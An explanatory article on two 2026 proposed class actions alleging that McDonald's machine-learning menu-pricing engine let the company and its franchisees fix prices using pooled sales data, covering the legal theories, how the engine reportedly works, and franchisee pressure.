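# The McDonald's class actions over AI-assisted menu pricing

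## The two lawsuits and the franchise system they concern

*Thomas v. McDonald's USA* and *Rossi v. McDonald's Corporation* are lawsuits about how McDonald's restaurants in the United States arrive at their menu prices. Customers filed both in October 2026 in the federal district court in Chicago. Both concern the company's pricing engine, a machine-learning system that recommends a price for each menu item at each restaurant. The plaintiffs allege, but have not so far proved, that the engine draws on the private sales records of restaurants that ought to compete with one another, and that McDonald's and the restaurants' owners have used it to raise prices together. McDonald's replies that the owners set their own prices and that the engine only recommends them.

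Both suits are proposed class actions. In a class action, one person sues on behalf of many others who have the same claim, and "proposed" means that no judge has yet allowed the suit to proceed in that form.

### The complaints

Michael Thomas lives in DeKalb, Illinois, and often eats at McDonald's. According to the Los Angeles Times' *McDonald’s sued over AI pricing tool accused of raising menu prices* (2026), he orders a Quarter Pounder with cheese, french fries and a Coke, and he noticed that the restaurants near his home charged different prices. These differences don't establish whether the restaurants coordinated their prices. Thomas's grievance is that the prices were too high, whether or not they matched.

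Thomas sued on 2 October (No. 1:26-cv-12149). PYMNTS's *McDonald’s Hit With Antitrust Suit Over AI-Assisted Menu Pricing* reports that Reuters had published an investigation of the pricing engine on 29 September. Because he had only just sued, Thomas had no right yet to see McDonald's internal records. His lawyers, at the Clarkson Law Firm, therefore relied on public reporting and on McDonald's own documents, including the disclosure document it gives prospective franchisees, according to the National Law Review.

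The defendants are McDonald's Corp. and its subsidiary McDonald's USA, LLC. Thomas has not sued any franchisee, although he alleges that the franchisees took part. US antitrust law allows this, because it makes each member of a conspiracy liable for all the harm the conspiracy did, including harm from sales that other members made. Richards (2026), in *McDonald's class action alleges company used AI to fix franchise menu prices*, lists four claims:

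- price fixing, under Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the part of the main US antitrust statute that forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade
- exchange of information, also under Section 1, for the pooling of competitors' sales data
- a claim under the Illinois Antitrust Act
- a claim under the Illinois Consumer Fraud and Deceptive Business Practices Act, which bars unfair business practices.

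If Thomas fails to show that the restaurants agreed on prices, he could still argue under the information claim that they agreed to pool nonpublic data and that the pooling itself harmed competition. Nonpublic data here means business information that competitors cannot ordinarily see, such as one restaurant's sales by item.

Thomas wants to represent everyone in the United States who bought menu items at any McDonald's, with a separate subclass of Illinois residents for the Illinois Antitrust Act claim. Reuters' *McDonald's hit with class action alleging AI-powered menu price-fixing* (2026) puts the possible size of the national class in the millions. Thomas has not named a sum. He asks for triple damages, refunds of the money McDonald's allegedly gained, an order ending the arrangement and his legal fees. Tripling applies to the overcharge, which is the difference between the price a customer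 paid and the price the restaurant would have charged without the violation. For example, if a court found an overcharge of 20 cents on a burger, the buyer's damages would be 60 cents, too little to justify suing alone.

As evidence of harm, Thomas cites a May 2024 McDonald's fact sheet reporting that average menu prices rose about 40% between 2019 and 2024. The company attributed the increase to its costs and Thomas links it to the rollout of the pricing tool, but the figure alone is consistent with either explanation.

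The second suit, *Rossi* (No. 1:26-cv-12651), followed on 15 October. Mathur-Ashton (2026), in *McDonald's Used Deloitte Tool To Fix Menu Prices, Suit Says*, reported much the same core allegation as in the first suit, that the pricing system uses confidential transaction data from restaurants that are supposed to be rivals. Unlike the first suit, *Rossi* also names the consulting firm Deloitte Consulting LLP as a defendant, which allegedly operated the part of the system that franchisees see. The proposed class includes anyone who bought menu items at a US McDonald's from 1 January 2019, whether McDonald's or a franchisee ran the restaurant. The alleged conspiracy began no later than 2019.

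Thomas also starts his account in 2019, when McDonald's bought Dynamic Yield, an AI company, for $300 million. But McDonald's told the Associated Press that it has used an AI-enhanced pricing tool for more than a decade, and that it was collecting data and recommending prices to franchisees long before that. If so, the recommendations began several years before the alleged conspiracy, and the plaintiffs will have to explain what changed in 2019.

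### McDonald's denial

McDonald's called the Thomas suit "filled with inaccuracies" and promised to defend itself vigorously. In a statement printed by the Los Angeles Times, it said "AI does not set menu prices at McDonald's restaurants – McDonald's franchisees do." It described the tools as optional and said they "do not automate, coordinate or fix pricing in any way." It also told Reuters that businesses in many industries use pricing recommendations and analytics.

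The two sides disagree about whether the tools are optional. Thomas alleges that McDonald's has required franchisees to use its approved pricing tools since January 2026, and that owners who depart from the recommendations may be penalized when their franchises come up for renewal. But McDonald's could require franchisees to use the tools without requiring them to charge the recommended prices, so both sides could be describing the same rule.

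The statement that franchisees set the prices is also incomplete, because it does not cover the restaurants that McDonald's runs itself.

### How McDonald's franchises its restaurants

A franchisor licenses its brand to franchisees, which are separate businesses that own and run their restaurants. McDonald's has about 14,000 restaurants in the United States. Franchisees own and operate about 95% of them, or roughly 13,300, and the company owns the remaining 700 or so.

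The franchise agreement describes franchisees as independent contractors and does not promise them exclusive territories. Another McDonald's, run by a different franchisee or by the company itself, may draw on the same customers. According to the National Law Review, McDonald's has defended this arrangement as deliberate. In a 2023 submission to the Federal Trade Commission, one of the two federal antitrust agencies, it argued that competition from nearby locations encourages franchisees to keep up their quality. Thomas's lawyers quote the submission in their complaint because it shows that McDonald's told a regulator its restaurants compete with each other.

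McDonald's has also said repeatedly that franchisees set their own prices. It told customers this in an open letter in May 2024, when it was facing criticism over the cost of its food. Joe Erlinger, the president of McDonald's USA, said the same that year, and Morgan Flatley, the global chief marketing officer, told investors in September 2026 that franchisees "retain control over independent pricing decisions."

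There is some evidence that this independence is real. In August 2026 the chief executive, Chris Kempczinski, told investors that only 60% of US restaurants were offering a menu of ten items for under $3 that McDonald's had proposed. He added that the company could not simply "flip the switch" and had to talk to franchisees first. But franchisees have an obvious reason to resist discounts and might welcome advice to charge more, so their response to this menu is weak evidence of how often they reject the pricing engine's advice.

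### Section 1 and the two kinds of agreement

Section 1 applies only to agreements, so a single firm does not break it by charging high prices, however high, or by centrally planning the prices of its own branches. In its September investigation, Reuters compared two company-owned McDonald's restaurants about two miles apart in Fresno, California. As PYMNTS recounts, a Big Mac cost $5.69 at one and $6.89 at the other, and Reuters could not establish whether the pricing technology had caused the gap. Even if it had, McDonald's would only have been setting its own prices, not agreeing on them with another firm.

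If a franchisee runs one or both of those restaurants, the legal position changes, because separate businesses can make agreements with each other. Antitrust law calls an agreement horizontal if it is between competitors at the same level of a market, such as two restaurants, and vertical if it is between firms at different levels, such as a franchisor and a franchisee. If two franchisees in the same town agree to charge $6 for a Big Mac, they are engaged in horizontal price fixing, which courts condemn without asking whether it did any good. If McDonald's instead tells each of them separately that $6 would be a sensible price, and each decides to charge it, there may be no agreement on price at all. Any agreement there is would be vertical, and courts usually judge those far more leniently.

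The alleged arrangement falls between these two cases. Each franchisee sends sales data to McDonald's and receives a recommendation back, which looks vertical. But if each franchisee knows that the others are doing the same, and that everyone's data shapes everyone's recommendations, the franchisees may in effect be dealing with one another through McDonald's. Kelley Drye's *McDonald's AI Pricing Lawsuit Highlights Growing Antitrust Risk* (2026), a law firm's briefing for companies that use such tools, says Thomas's core theory is that a central platform that takes in competitors' nonpublic data and returns recommended prices can be the vehicle for an unlawful agreement.

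McDonald's is the franchisor, but it also operates some 700 restaurants itself, and these may compete with its franchisees' restaurants. An agreement between McDonald's and a franchisee could therefore be partly horizontal, meaning between competitors, even if the franchisees had no dealings with each other.

### A first case within one brand

Before October 2026, customers and tenants had brought many suits over shared pricing software in industries including hotels, apartment rentals and health insurance. *McDonald's Antitrust Suits Spotlight Risks Of AI Pricing Tools* (Vegari and Anderson, 2026) places the two McDonald's cases among them. Most of the earlier suits alleged that companies with separate brands had pooled their data through an outside software vendor. The Thomas suit appears to be the first to make this kind of argument about franchises under a single brand, according to Claims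 Journal's *AI Pricing Lawsuit Against McDonald's Raises New Antitrust Questions* (2026).

That difference may help McDonald's. Rival hotel chains clearly compete, but Daniel Francis, who teaches antitrust law at New York University, told Claims Journal that McDonald's restaurants "are just not competing with each other in any plausible sense", because their competitors are the other chains. He said restaurants under one franchise naturally coordinate their menus and how they sell their food, and using an algorithm does not change that. If he is right, the plaintiffs' case fails almost at the start, because there is no competition between the restaurants to suppress.

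The company's own submission to the Federal Trade Commission complicates this view. McDonald's wrote there about quality, and neighbouring restaurants can compete on clean tables and quick service while hardly competing on price. But a customer who lives between two of them and knows that one charges a dollar less for the same burger has good reason to drive to the cheaper one. Evidence is needed to show how many customers do this, and Francis himself expects the real extent of franchisees' freedom over prices to be a key issue. McDonald's also has difficulty choosing which argument to press, because the more firmly it insists that franchisees set their own prices, the more they look like separate businesses capable of an unlawful agreement.

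A similar case followed the McDonald's lawsuits on 23 November, when a customer named Andy Garcia filed a proposed class action in Maryland against the burger chain Wendy's and NCR Voyix, which supplies a point-of-sale system that Wendy's uses. According to CBS News' *Wendy's "pricing scheme" inflated menu prices, lawsuit alleges*, he accuses Wendy's of collecting sensitive transaction data from franchisees and conspiring with them to raise prices between 2016 and 2022.

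### Where the cases stand

A class action begins with the complaint, which sets out the plaintiff's allegations. The defendant can answer it or file a motion to dismiss, a request to end the case early because the alleged facts, even if true, do not make out a plausible claim. The judge does not weigh evidence at this stage. The ruling on this motion has been decisive in many suits over pricing software. One appeals court upheld the dismissal of a case against Las Vegas hotels, while another revived a case against Atlantic City casino-hotels in July 2026.

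If a case survives, it moves into discovery, in which the parties must hand over documents and data and let witnesses be questioned under oath. This would be the McDonald's plaintiffs' first chance to see the engine's inputs and the company's records of which franchisees followed the engine's recommendations. The judge usually decides after at least some discovery whether to certify a class, which lets one plaintiff sue on behalf of many people with the same claim. Without certification, Thomas could recover only for his own meals. The case then goes to trial or, more often, settles, and a class action settlement needs the judge's approval.

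The two McDonald's cases are at an early stage. At the start of November 2026, McDonald's had not filed an answer to the Thomas complaint, according to the National Law Review. Several more suits against the company have followed the first. Late in the month, the plaintiffs' lawyers were competing to lead the suits, Reuters reported in a story that Boursorama published in French as *Les cabinets d'avocats des plaignants se disputent la direction des actions*. Clarkson has asked the court to appoint it jointly with Berger Montague and Scott+Scott, both of which already help lead other cases over pricing algorithms. Fegan Scott wants to lead alone and argues that three firms would run up needless costs when a small Chicago team would be enough. McDonald's has hired White & Case. Reuters reported no decision on the leadership, no order merging the suits and no motion to dismiss.

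The lawyers are competing for the lead role partly because lead lawyers usually receive a larger share of any fees. The choice of lead lawyers can also affect which claims McDonald's must answer. When a court merges similar class actions, the lead lawyers commonly write one new complaint to replace the separate ones. They may drop some of Thomas's four claims, add others, or decide whether Deloitte stays in the case.

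## How the pricing engine turns sales data into a recommended price

McDonald's has not published how its pricing engine works. The fullest account so far is Reuters' September investigation, which NDTV republished. Reuters interviewed nine people with first-hand knowledge of the company's strategy and reviewed screenshots, taken in August 2026, of the online portal where franchisees see their recommended prices. McDonald's called the reporting "speculative and uninformed" but has not denied that AI is involved. The screenshots are good evidence of what franchisees see but much weaker evidence of how the engine calculates prices.

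### From the till to the franchisee's screen

According to Richards, the Thomas complaint alleges that McDonald's requires every restaurant to use a point-of-sale system, which records orders and payments and sends the sales data to the company. McDonald's disclosure document for prospective franchisees supports this. National Law Review reports that the complaint quotes the document as placing transaction-level data on McDonald's servers, with "no contractual limits on its right to access such information." The data includes each restaurant's product mix, which is how much it sells of each item.

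Franchisees also send McDonald's monthly profit-and-loss statements, which show a restaurant's costs as well as its revenue. It isn't clear whether the engine uses these statements. They would be useful for setting prices, because the best price for a burger depends partly on what it costs to make, but a franchisor has other reasons to want them, such as spotting a restaurant in trouble.

The portal also contains the prices of nearby competitors, including Wendy's and Burger King, taken from their public online menus. According to ETV Bharat's *McDonald's Sued Over AI Tool That Recommends Prices To US Franchisees* (2026), an Associated Press story, McDonald's has confirmed that the tool uses competitors' prices, along with a store's sales, its location and other factors.

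Both lawsuits are about the restaurants' nonpublic sales records. A franchisee can read the price of a Big Mac off the menu at a nearby McDonald's, but cannot see how many that restaurant sold last week, or how many fewer it sold after its last price increase.

The engine uses machine learning to analyse millions of transactions a day and estimate how sensitive each restaurant's customers are to price. One message in the screenshots read "Your restaurant is showing MEDIUM SENSITIVITY to Price", a rating based partly on "customer willingness to pay in your area." The engine then generates what McDonald's calls "the optimal price" for every item at every location, including the discounted coffee for seniors. Company documents show that McDonald's sends franchisees this guidance at least three times a year. Franchisees decide whether to charge the recommended prices, but McDonald's records the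 differences between those prices and the ones they set.

The public evidence doesn't show how much one restaurant's data affects another's recommended price. Morgan Flatley, the marketing chief, told investors that the recommendations are "informed by millions of transactions and a broad range of market data", according to *Reinventing the McRipoff* (2026), a collection of such remarks compiled by Groundwork Collaborative, an advocacy group that wants McDonald's to shut the engine down. Her description fits very different designs. The engine might learn general patterns from the whole country, such as that customers beside motorways care less about price, and apply them to a restaurant using only that restaurant's own sales. Or it might use last month's sales at the McDonald's two miles away to work out what this one can charge. In that case, a franchisee would be profiting from a direct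 competitor's private records, which is much closer to what the plaintiffs allege.

### Price sensitivity and the "optimal" price

Economists measure sensitivity to price by price elasticity, the percentage change in the quantity sold when the price changes by 1%. The figure is normally negative because sales fall when prices rise, but this section omits the minus sign for simplicity. If a burger's elasticity is 4, raising its price by 1% reduces the number sold by about 4%.

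Suppose a burger costs $3 to make, counting only costs that grow with each extra burger, such as the beef and the bun. Suppose also that its elasticity, e, is the same at every price and greater than 1. At a price p the restaurant sells k × p^(−e) burgers, where k reflects how busy it is, and its profit is (p − 3) × k × p^(−e). That profit is highest when

p = 3e / (e − 1)

With an elasticity of 4, the best price is $4.00. With an elasticity of 3, it is $4.50.

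At $4.00, the restaurant makes $1 on each burger, so raising the price by 1%, or 4 cents, adds 4% to what it makes per burger. But the increase also loses 4% of burger sales, so the restaurant ends up no better off. At any lower price, a 1% increase would be worthwhile. When the elasticity is 3, a 1% increase loses only 3% of sales, so the gains and losses don't balance until the price reaches $4.50.

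So two restaurants with identical burgers and costs could receive recommendations 50 cents apart, only because customers near one of them are more sensitive to price. If the engine mistakenly estimated an elasticity of 2 when the true value was 3, the formula would give $6.00 instead of $4.50.

This is a textbook simplification. McDonald's has not disclosed the engine's actual model or objective. Customers' sensitivity to price usually changes as prices rise. A customer put off by a higher burger price may also buy nuggets instead of leaving, so an engine that prices a whole menu has to account for how each item's price affects sales of the others.

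Estimating the elasticity is harder than using it. If a restaurant raises the price of a Big Mac by 5%, from $5.00 to $5.25, and weekly sales fall by 15%, from 1,000 to 850, the elasticity appears to be about 3. But if the local school closed for the summer that same week, some of those sales would have been lost anyway. A restaurant that changes its prices a few times a year has too little data to separate the two causes. Thousands of restaurants together have far more, which gives McDonald's a legitimate reason to pool their data. Pooling also means that the accuracy of one franchisee's recommendation may depend on other franchisees' private records.

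The highest price publicly linked to the engine is about $18 for a Big Mac meal. George Michell, a Connecticut franchisee, alleges in a lawsuit of his own that the company's tools suggested it in 2023 for a restaurant off a state turnpike. McDonald's disputes the suit, and Reuters could not establish what the tool had recommended. The price caused an outcry online, but Michell said in a filing that it "caused no loss of sales" at the restaurant. Low price sensitivity is believable there because drivers on a turnpike have few other places to eat. It's harder to believe that the price had no effect on sales, because a restaurant that loses no customers when it raises its price could make more money by raising it again.

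Reuters found a more ordinary gap in Fresno, where a Big Mac cost $5.69 at one company-owned restaurant and $6.89, or 21% more, at another. If a burger costs $3 to make, as in the example above, elasticities of about 2.1 and 1.8 would produce those two prices. So would equal elasticities, if the burger cost 63 cents more to make at the more expensive restaurant. The prices alone therefore can't show whether the engine was responsible. McDonald's said that costs and other factors vary, and that restaurants even a few miles apart can belong to distinct markets.

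Three franchisees told Reuters that the engine had widened existing price gaps between restaurants, including between neighbourhoods in the same area. Their accounts are stronger than the Fresno evidence because franchisees see the recommendations as well as the prices, but three accounts are too few to show whether this happened across some 13,300 franchised restaurants.

The recommended price also depends on whether the engine maximizes McDonald's income or the franchisee's profit. McDonald's makes most of its money by taking a percentage of its franchisees' revenue, whatever their profits, while a franchisee keeps what remains after costs. The burger in the example costs $3 to make and has an elasticity of 3. If a restaurant sells 1,000 of them at $4.50, it takes in $4,500 and keeps $1,500 after the cost of making them. At $4.00 it would sell about 1,424, take in $5,695 and keep $1,424.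 The lower price raises the revenue from which McDonald's takes its share by 27%, but reduces the franchisee's margin by 5% even before the franchisee pays that share.

An engine designed to increase revenue would therefore recommend lower prices than one designed to increase franchisees' profits. Some franchisees told Reuters that the engine recommended large increases during and after the pandemic, but that its recommendations in recent months have been more conservative, including some cuts, and have caused friction with headquarters. McDonald's may have changed the engine's objective, or customers may have become more sensitive to price after several years of inflation, which would lower the recommendations even if the objective stayed the same.

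### Rules that people added to the model

The recommendations reflect instructions from McDonald's as well as the model's estimates. Two former employees of Tiger Analytics, a data consultancy, told Reuters that their firm runs the AI platform and that McDonald's regularly gave it rules and corporate targets, such as attracting more customers. According to Clubic's *Votre Big Mac n’aura bientôt plus le même prix partout*, a French account of the investigation, McDonald's asked Tiger, for example, to concentrate increases on items whose prices had not risen for at least two years and to exempt ice cream and drinks from increases during the summer.

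Neither rule follows from elasticity estimates alone. People want ice cream and cold drinks most in summer, so a model based on demand might well recommend charging more for them then. The two-year rule would favour raising the price of a fish sandwich that had not changed in years over that of a chicken sandwich that went up last spring, even if the model found equal room to raise both. McDonald's may have wanted to avoid repeatedly raising the same few prices, which customers would notice.

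People at McDonald's decide part of what the engine recommends through these rules. The model's recommendations may differ between neighbouring restaurants because their customers differ, but a rule about ice cream leads to the same recommendation for every restaurant it covers. If most franchisees followed it, their prices would hold steady on the same items in the same months, even if they had never spoken to each other. Customers would benefit from this rule, but McDonald's could use the same method to guide price increases.

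### The alleged 30% rule

Thomas alleges another rule, which would make a restaurant's recommendation depend directly on what other restaurants had done. As National Law Review describes the rule, the engine considers recommending an increase for an item when at least 30% of stores have recently raised their prices for it. Richards makes the stronger claim that the tool suggests an increase once 30% of stores have made one. The complaint relies on public reporting for this rule, not on an internal McDonald's document, and the exact wording could prove important.

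Suppose 100 stores all sell fries at the same price. Costs go up, and 29 of the owners decide to charge more. Under the stronger version of the rule, the engine doesn't yet recommend an increase to the other 71. But if one more owner raises the price, the total reaches 30 and the engine recommends an increase to the remaining 70. If 60% of them accept, that one owner's decision leads to 42 more increases, for a total of 72. If only 20% accept, it leads to 14 more, for a total of 44. The harm that such a rule could do therefore depends heavily on how often franchisees follow the engine's recommendations.

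The process could also repeat. If the 42 increases still counted as recent when McDonald's sent out its next guidance, the share of stores that had recently raised the price would be 72%, far above the threshold. The engine might then recommend another increase even though costs had not changed. And if the engine had recommended some of the first 30 increases, it would have been responding to its own recommendations from the start.

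The word "considers" in the National Law Review's version allows a more innocent reading. The 30% could be a minimum that must be met before the engine may recommend any increase, with the recommendation itself based on other factors. If only 29 stores charged more, the rule would block an increase that the model would otherwise recommend. A pricing team might want this to keep restaurants' prices from rising too far above the market.

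The threshold's effect also depends heavily on which stores it counts. A national threshold would mostly pick up things that affect every store, such as the price of beef, but if it covered only one town, the engine would be recommending that restaurants follow their neighbours.

Even as a limit, the rule would tie each restaurant's recommendation to other restaurants' prices, so it helps Thomas's price-fixing claim. It helps his information claim less, because the engine could apply a 30% threshold without using nonpublic data. Menu prices are visible in the McDonald's app, where Reuters found the Fresno prices.

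### Who runs which part

Reuters' sources say that Tiger Analytics runs the AI platform, while the *Rossi* complaint alleges that Deloitte operated the part that franchisees deal with. Both could be right if Tiger runs the model that calculates the prices and Deloitte presents the results to franchisees and advises them. That division is an inference, and McDonald's has confirmed neither account. According to the National Law Review, the *Rossi* complaint also alleges that Deloitte did more than license software. Mathur-Ashton's report adds that the confidential data allegedly came from company-owned restaurants as well as franchises. If so, McDonald's contributed data as a restaurant operator as well as collecting it as a franchisor.

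McDonald's *Supplemental Information on Global Franchising Standards Update* says that pricing remains up to franchisees, who deal directly with "Third-Party Pricing Advisors" that it does not name. Restaurant Business likewise reports that operators work with a third-party pricing consultant. The internal notice that Reuters saw refers to a consultant McDonald's has approved, and the former Tiger employees describe McDonald's supplying the rules, so the company may be less removed from the advice than the use of outside advisers suggests. An outside firm that advises many franchisees is also something else they have in common.

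McDonald's franchisees shared pricing advisers before the present engine existed. CSP Daily News reported, apparently in 2009, that a consultancy called Revenue Management Solutions had advised McDonald's franchisees in 30 countries. The firm's presentation materials credited its strategies with higher profits at 7,000 US restaurants over four years. The National Leadership Council, a franchisee group close to McDonald's management, urged owners to use the firm's "scientific approach" and warned that raising prices immediately in response to higher costs would hurt profits. According to the report, it was hard to tell how far McDonald's endorsed the consultancy's advice, though the company gave it access to franchisees.

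### When the engine began

That history supports McDonald's claim that it was recommending prices long before it had an AI-enhanced tool. McDonald's dates that tool to more than a decade ago, or before October 2016. Reuters says McDonald's has used some form of AI pricing tool since at least 2019, which is consistent with the earlier date.

In December 2023 Jill McDonald, then president of the company's international operated markets, told investors that as it gathered more data from its loyalty programme it would "leverage machine learning at scale and get even smarter" with its pricing. She was describing future plans, although the company now says it had an AI-enhanced tool some seven years earlier. Her division covered markets outside the United States, which may have been behind. Or the company may now be using "AI-enhanced" for older statistical methods that nobody called AI at the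 time.

Thomas ties the engine to the 2019 purchase of Dynamic Yield and alleges that McDonald's has run a centralized pricing tool ever since. But Dynamic Yield's main business was personalization, not price setting. When McDonald's announced the purchase, it said it would use the technology to change what its drive-through menu boards displayed according to the time of day, the weather and how busy the restaurant was. A board could promote iced coffee on a hot afternoon, for example, without changing any prices. McDonald's agreed in December 2021 to sell Dynamic Yield to Mastercard, and the sale closed in 2022.

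The purchase is therefore weak evidence of when the pricing engine began. McDonald's may have adapted some of the technology for pricing or kept people who understood it, but Thomas will need documents to show that. The sale also makes it unlikely that the portal Reuters saw in 2026 was just a renamed version of Dynamic Yield's product.

### What McDonald's told investors and what it told the public

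McDonald's executives have described the engine to investors for years, usually as a strength. In 2023 Kempczinski, the chief executive, said the company had developed proprietary tools to evaluate pricing at individual restaurants. That December, according to Nation's Restaurant News, Jill McDonald said that some customers are more price-sensitive than others, that McDonald's had long had an opportunity "to get more targeted in its pricing", and that it was evaluating prices for individual restaurants and menu items. In quotations that Groundwork Collaborative collected, she described the benefit as "limiting customer resistance" and being able to "price at a level that the consumer will accept".

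Executives also told investors that franchisees were following the pricing recommendations, calling implementation "very strong" in October 2022 and "high" in December 2023. On the earnings call of 4 August 2026, Kempczinski said McDonald's was close to having its major markets on a single app, loyalty programme and pricing engine (Stone, 2026, *McDonald's Unifies Data from Nearly 220 Million Loyalty Users*). The company is also moving data from those markets into a common data store.

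After the Reuters investigation, McDonald's took a different tone with the public, describing the portal as "a tool, not a mandate" and then publishing a six-part rebuttal, which Digital Trends' *McDonald's is accused of AI-driven pricing* summarizes. In the rebuttal, McDonald's repeats that franchisees set the prices and says that AI does not decide what any individual customer pays. It says the recommendations reflect local costs, competition and demand, and that franchisees are free to reject them. McDonald's also calls data-informed pricing a standard practice.

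The executives' quoted remarks don't show that they had told Wall Street "the opposite," as Groundwork argues. An executive who says that franchisees adopt most recommendations is still talking about recommendations, and "a level that the consumer will accept" bluntly describes what nearly every business tries to find. The claim that this practice is standard also has some support. Reuters reports that other fast-food companies, including Yum Brands, the owner of KFC and Taco Bell, are turning to AI for help with pricing, though Wendy's and Burger King told Reuters that they do not use AI in pricing decisions.

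The investor statements cast more doubt on what a McDonald's spokesman told the Associated Press: "All we do is provide the context of what's going on". He added that the company cannot affect a restaurant's menu prices. A specific price for each item is more than context, and if adoption is high, the recommendations must affect what restaurants charge. The size of that effect is still unknown, because "high" and "very strong" are not figures and Jill McDonald was responsible for markets outside the United States. The adoption rate at each US restaurant would be far more useful to a court than any of these remarks.

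### Prices by restaurant, by hour and by person

The engine recommends different prices for different restaurants. Dynamic pricing usually means prices that change with demand from hour to hour or even minute to minute. McDonald's denies doing this, and the evidence supports the denial, because guidance that arrives a few times a year could not track changes in demand during the day. Some of the coverage made the engine sound like dynamic pricing, including *McDonald's is reportedly using AI to "dynamically" price its burgers* (Bonk, 2026).

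The confusion is understandable because other companies had recently upset customers with related pricing ideas. Wendy's faced heavy criticism in 2024 after its chief executive announced plans to test "dynamic pricing". The company said people had misconstrued his comments and that it never introduced the system. Instacart, a grocery delivery company, ran a limited test that showed different shoppers different prices for the same groceries, and ended it in December 2025 after a study exposed it.

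McDonald's also denies setting prices by person, which is what Instacart tested. The portal's wording is consistent with this denial because it refers to willingness to pay in an area, not to any one customer. Everyone who orders from the menu board in the same restaurant sees the same price.

Jill McDonald told investors in 2023 that loyalty data would make McDonald's discounts "less broad-based and more personalized." A customer with an app coupon for a dollar off a Big Mac pays less than a customer without one, even though the menu price is the same. Plexure, a technology firm in which McDonald's bought a 10% stake in 2019, runs the ordering app. Groundwork says the app can detect when customers tend to visit on payday, which would let McDonald's withhold a coupon from people who are likely to buy anyway. This capability is not evidence that McDonald's has done so. Both lawsuits concern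 menu prices, so neither depends on personalized discounts, but the discounts would make it harder to work out what each customer actually paid.

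## What happens when a franchisee ignores a recommendation

McDonald's says that a franchisee who dislikes a recommended price can charge a different one. The franchisees who complained to Reuters described pressure from the company to use its tools and accept its prices, but did not describe the engine overriding their choices.

McDonald's has the means to apply such pressure. It decides whether to renew a franchise agreement when it runs out, and who may open new restaurants. It also controls the real estate and charges rent as a percentage of sales, in some cases 18% or more, according to Restaurant Business' *With its new value standard, McDonald's makes another big change*. An owner who loses the franchise therefore usually loses the building too, and can't reopen there under another name. Thomas alleges that this gives McDonald's "significant leverage over its franchisees," ETV Bharat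 reported.

Leverage can affect prices even if McDonald's never uses it. Suppose a renewal is worth $2 million to an owner, and charging more than the engine recommends would bring in an extra $10,000 before the renewal decision. If the owner thinks doing so raises the chance of losing the renewal by one percentage point, the expected cost is $20,000, twice the gain. An owner who sees no risk can treat the recommendation as advice. The effect on prices therefore depends in large part on how owners believe McDonald's grades them.

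### The value standard of January 2026

McDonald's scores franchisees against a set of standards and uses the scores to help decide who may expand and who may renew. In December 2025 it told them it was adding a standard for value in the United States and its biggest international markets. According to Restaurant Business' *McDonald's is making value part of its franchise standards*, the company planned to assess owners' use of its pricing tools, their work with pricing consultants, their support for promotions and their business performance. McDonald's said it would also consider local circumstances.

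In a memo reported by WSFL, Mason Smoot, the chief restaurant officer for McDonald's USA, reassured owners that they "continue to set their own prices" but warned that the company had "strengthened individual accountability for value leadership". Andrew Gregory, who heads global franchising, also wrote of reinforcing accountability in a memo quoted by Verdict Foodservice, and gave the start date as 1 January 2026.

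In the internal notice that Reuters saw, McDonald's required franchisees to be "constructively engaging with McDonald's approved Pricing Consultant and Tools." This does not oblige them to charge a recommended price. An owner who met the consultant, considered the recommendation for fries and turned it down because local wages were high could fairly claim to have engaged constructively. It's less clear that an owner who turned down every recommendation for a year could claim the same. The December messages contained few details about enforcement.

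The standard also covers the outcomes of owners' pricing decisions, which Gregory told them McDonald's would assess "in relation to providing great value to our customers." An owner could open the portal, meet the consultant and still score badly because the resulting prices were too high. McDonald's calls the tools optional, which is hard to reconcile with grading franchisees partly on whether they use them.

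The National Owners Association, an independent group of McDonald's franchisees, objected before the standard took effect. It told members that their "price independence" had to continue, and warned that McDonald's might mark them down on subjective or changing criteria. Restaurant Business reported that the association also feared owners in expensive areas would have to cut prices "below sustainable levels". The association later drew up a 15-point "Franchisees Bill of Rights", which includes the freedom to make pricing decisions without intimidation, according to Tasting Table's *The Subtle Price Change You May Notice At McDonald's In 2026*. In response to the early criticism, McDonald's said that franchisees would keep setting prices and that its tools would help them make informed decisions.

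The association was worried about pressure to charge less. McDonald's introduced the standard because it thought some owners had raised prices too aggressively after the pandemic and driven away low-income customers. The plaintiffs allege that the pricing arrangement made food more expensive. The standard helps them show that McDonald's can penalize owners over prices, but penalizing owners for charging too much would normally benefit customers. Evidence that McDonald's pressured owners to raise prices in the years when the engine was reportedly recommending large increases would help the plaintiffs far more. Such evidence may be scarce, because owners whose own costs were rising sharply needed little persuading to charge more.

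### Calls, records and business reviews

A franchisee document from June 2026, which Reuters reviewed, shows that McDonald's keeps detailed records of when franchisees depart from its recommendations. Franchisees including Karen King, a former owner, said company officers had phoned them about prices that differed from the recommended ones. "You don't really have much of a choice anymore," King said, according to NDTV. McDonald's did not address her specific claims.

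Reuters wrote in September 2026 that King had retired "last summer." If that means the summer of 2025, she left before the value standard took effect, so the standard cannot explain the calls she received. Reuters also did not make clear whether the callers thought the owners' prices were too high or too low.

Five franchisees described various kinds of pressure, while one former franchisee said she hadn't felt compelled to take the recommended prices. These six people are not a representative sample, and franchisees with a grievance have more reason to talk to a reporter. If their accounts are accurate, McDonald's has pressured several owners, but we can't tell from six accounts how common this is. Reuters describes the pressure once as pressure to use the tools and once as pressure to use the prices. Pressure to use the prices would matter much more to the plaintiffs.

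McDonald's chief executive, Chris Kempczinski, has linked pricing to the reviews that affect a franchisee's future. On the earnings call of 4 August 2026, an analyst asked why so many franchisees had not fully adopted the menu of ten items for under $3 that McDonald's had launched in April. According to *麥當勞 (MCD) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), a transcript from the Taiwanese investment website Statementdog, Kempczinski said McDonald's was showing these owners how much better business was at restaurants that had followed the plan. He added that the company now discusses pricing in its business reviews, which affect "things like growth and eligibility", and that "pricing and pricing non-compliance in certain cases is part of those conversations."

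Kempczinski was talking about a national discount menu, not the engine's recommendations for every item, and he did not say that McDonald's had refused anyone a renewal. But "non-compliance" is a strange word for declining optional advice, and a franchisee who heard the call would have had good reason to think the wrong prices could count against them.

### Evidence that franchisees can refuse

The same call provides some of the best evidence for McDonald's side. Kempczinski said that only 60% to 65% of the system was "executing the recommended pricing architecture" for the menu, and that about a third was not. He was describing how many restaurants followed the recommended prices, though news reports have generally treated the 60% as the share offering the menu. He explained that any item priced under $3 technically qualifies. If McDonald's recommended $2.00 for small fries, for example,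 an owner could charge $2.99 and still have them on the menu.

Kempczinski thought some owners had seen this as a chance to raise prices, and Fortune (2026) reports that franchisees feared lower margins. Seven months after the value standard came into force, about a third of the system had departed from a pricing plan that the chief executive was publicly promoting, so those franchisees were not simply following orders.

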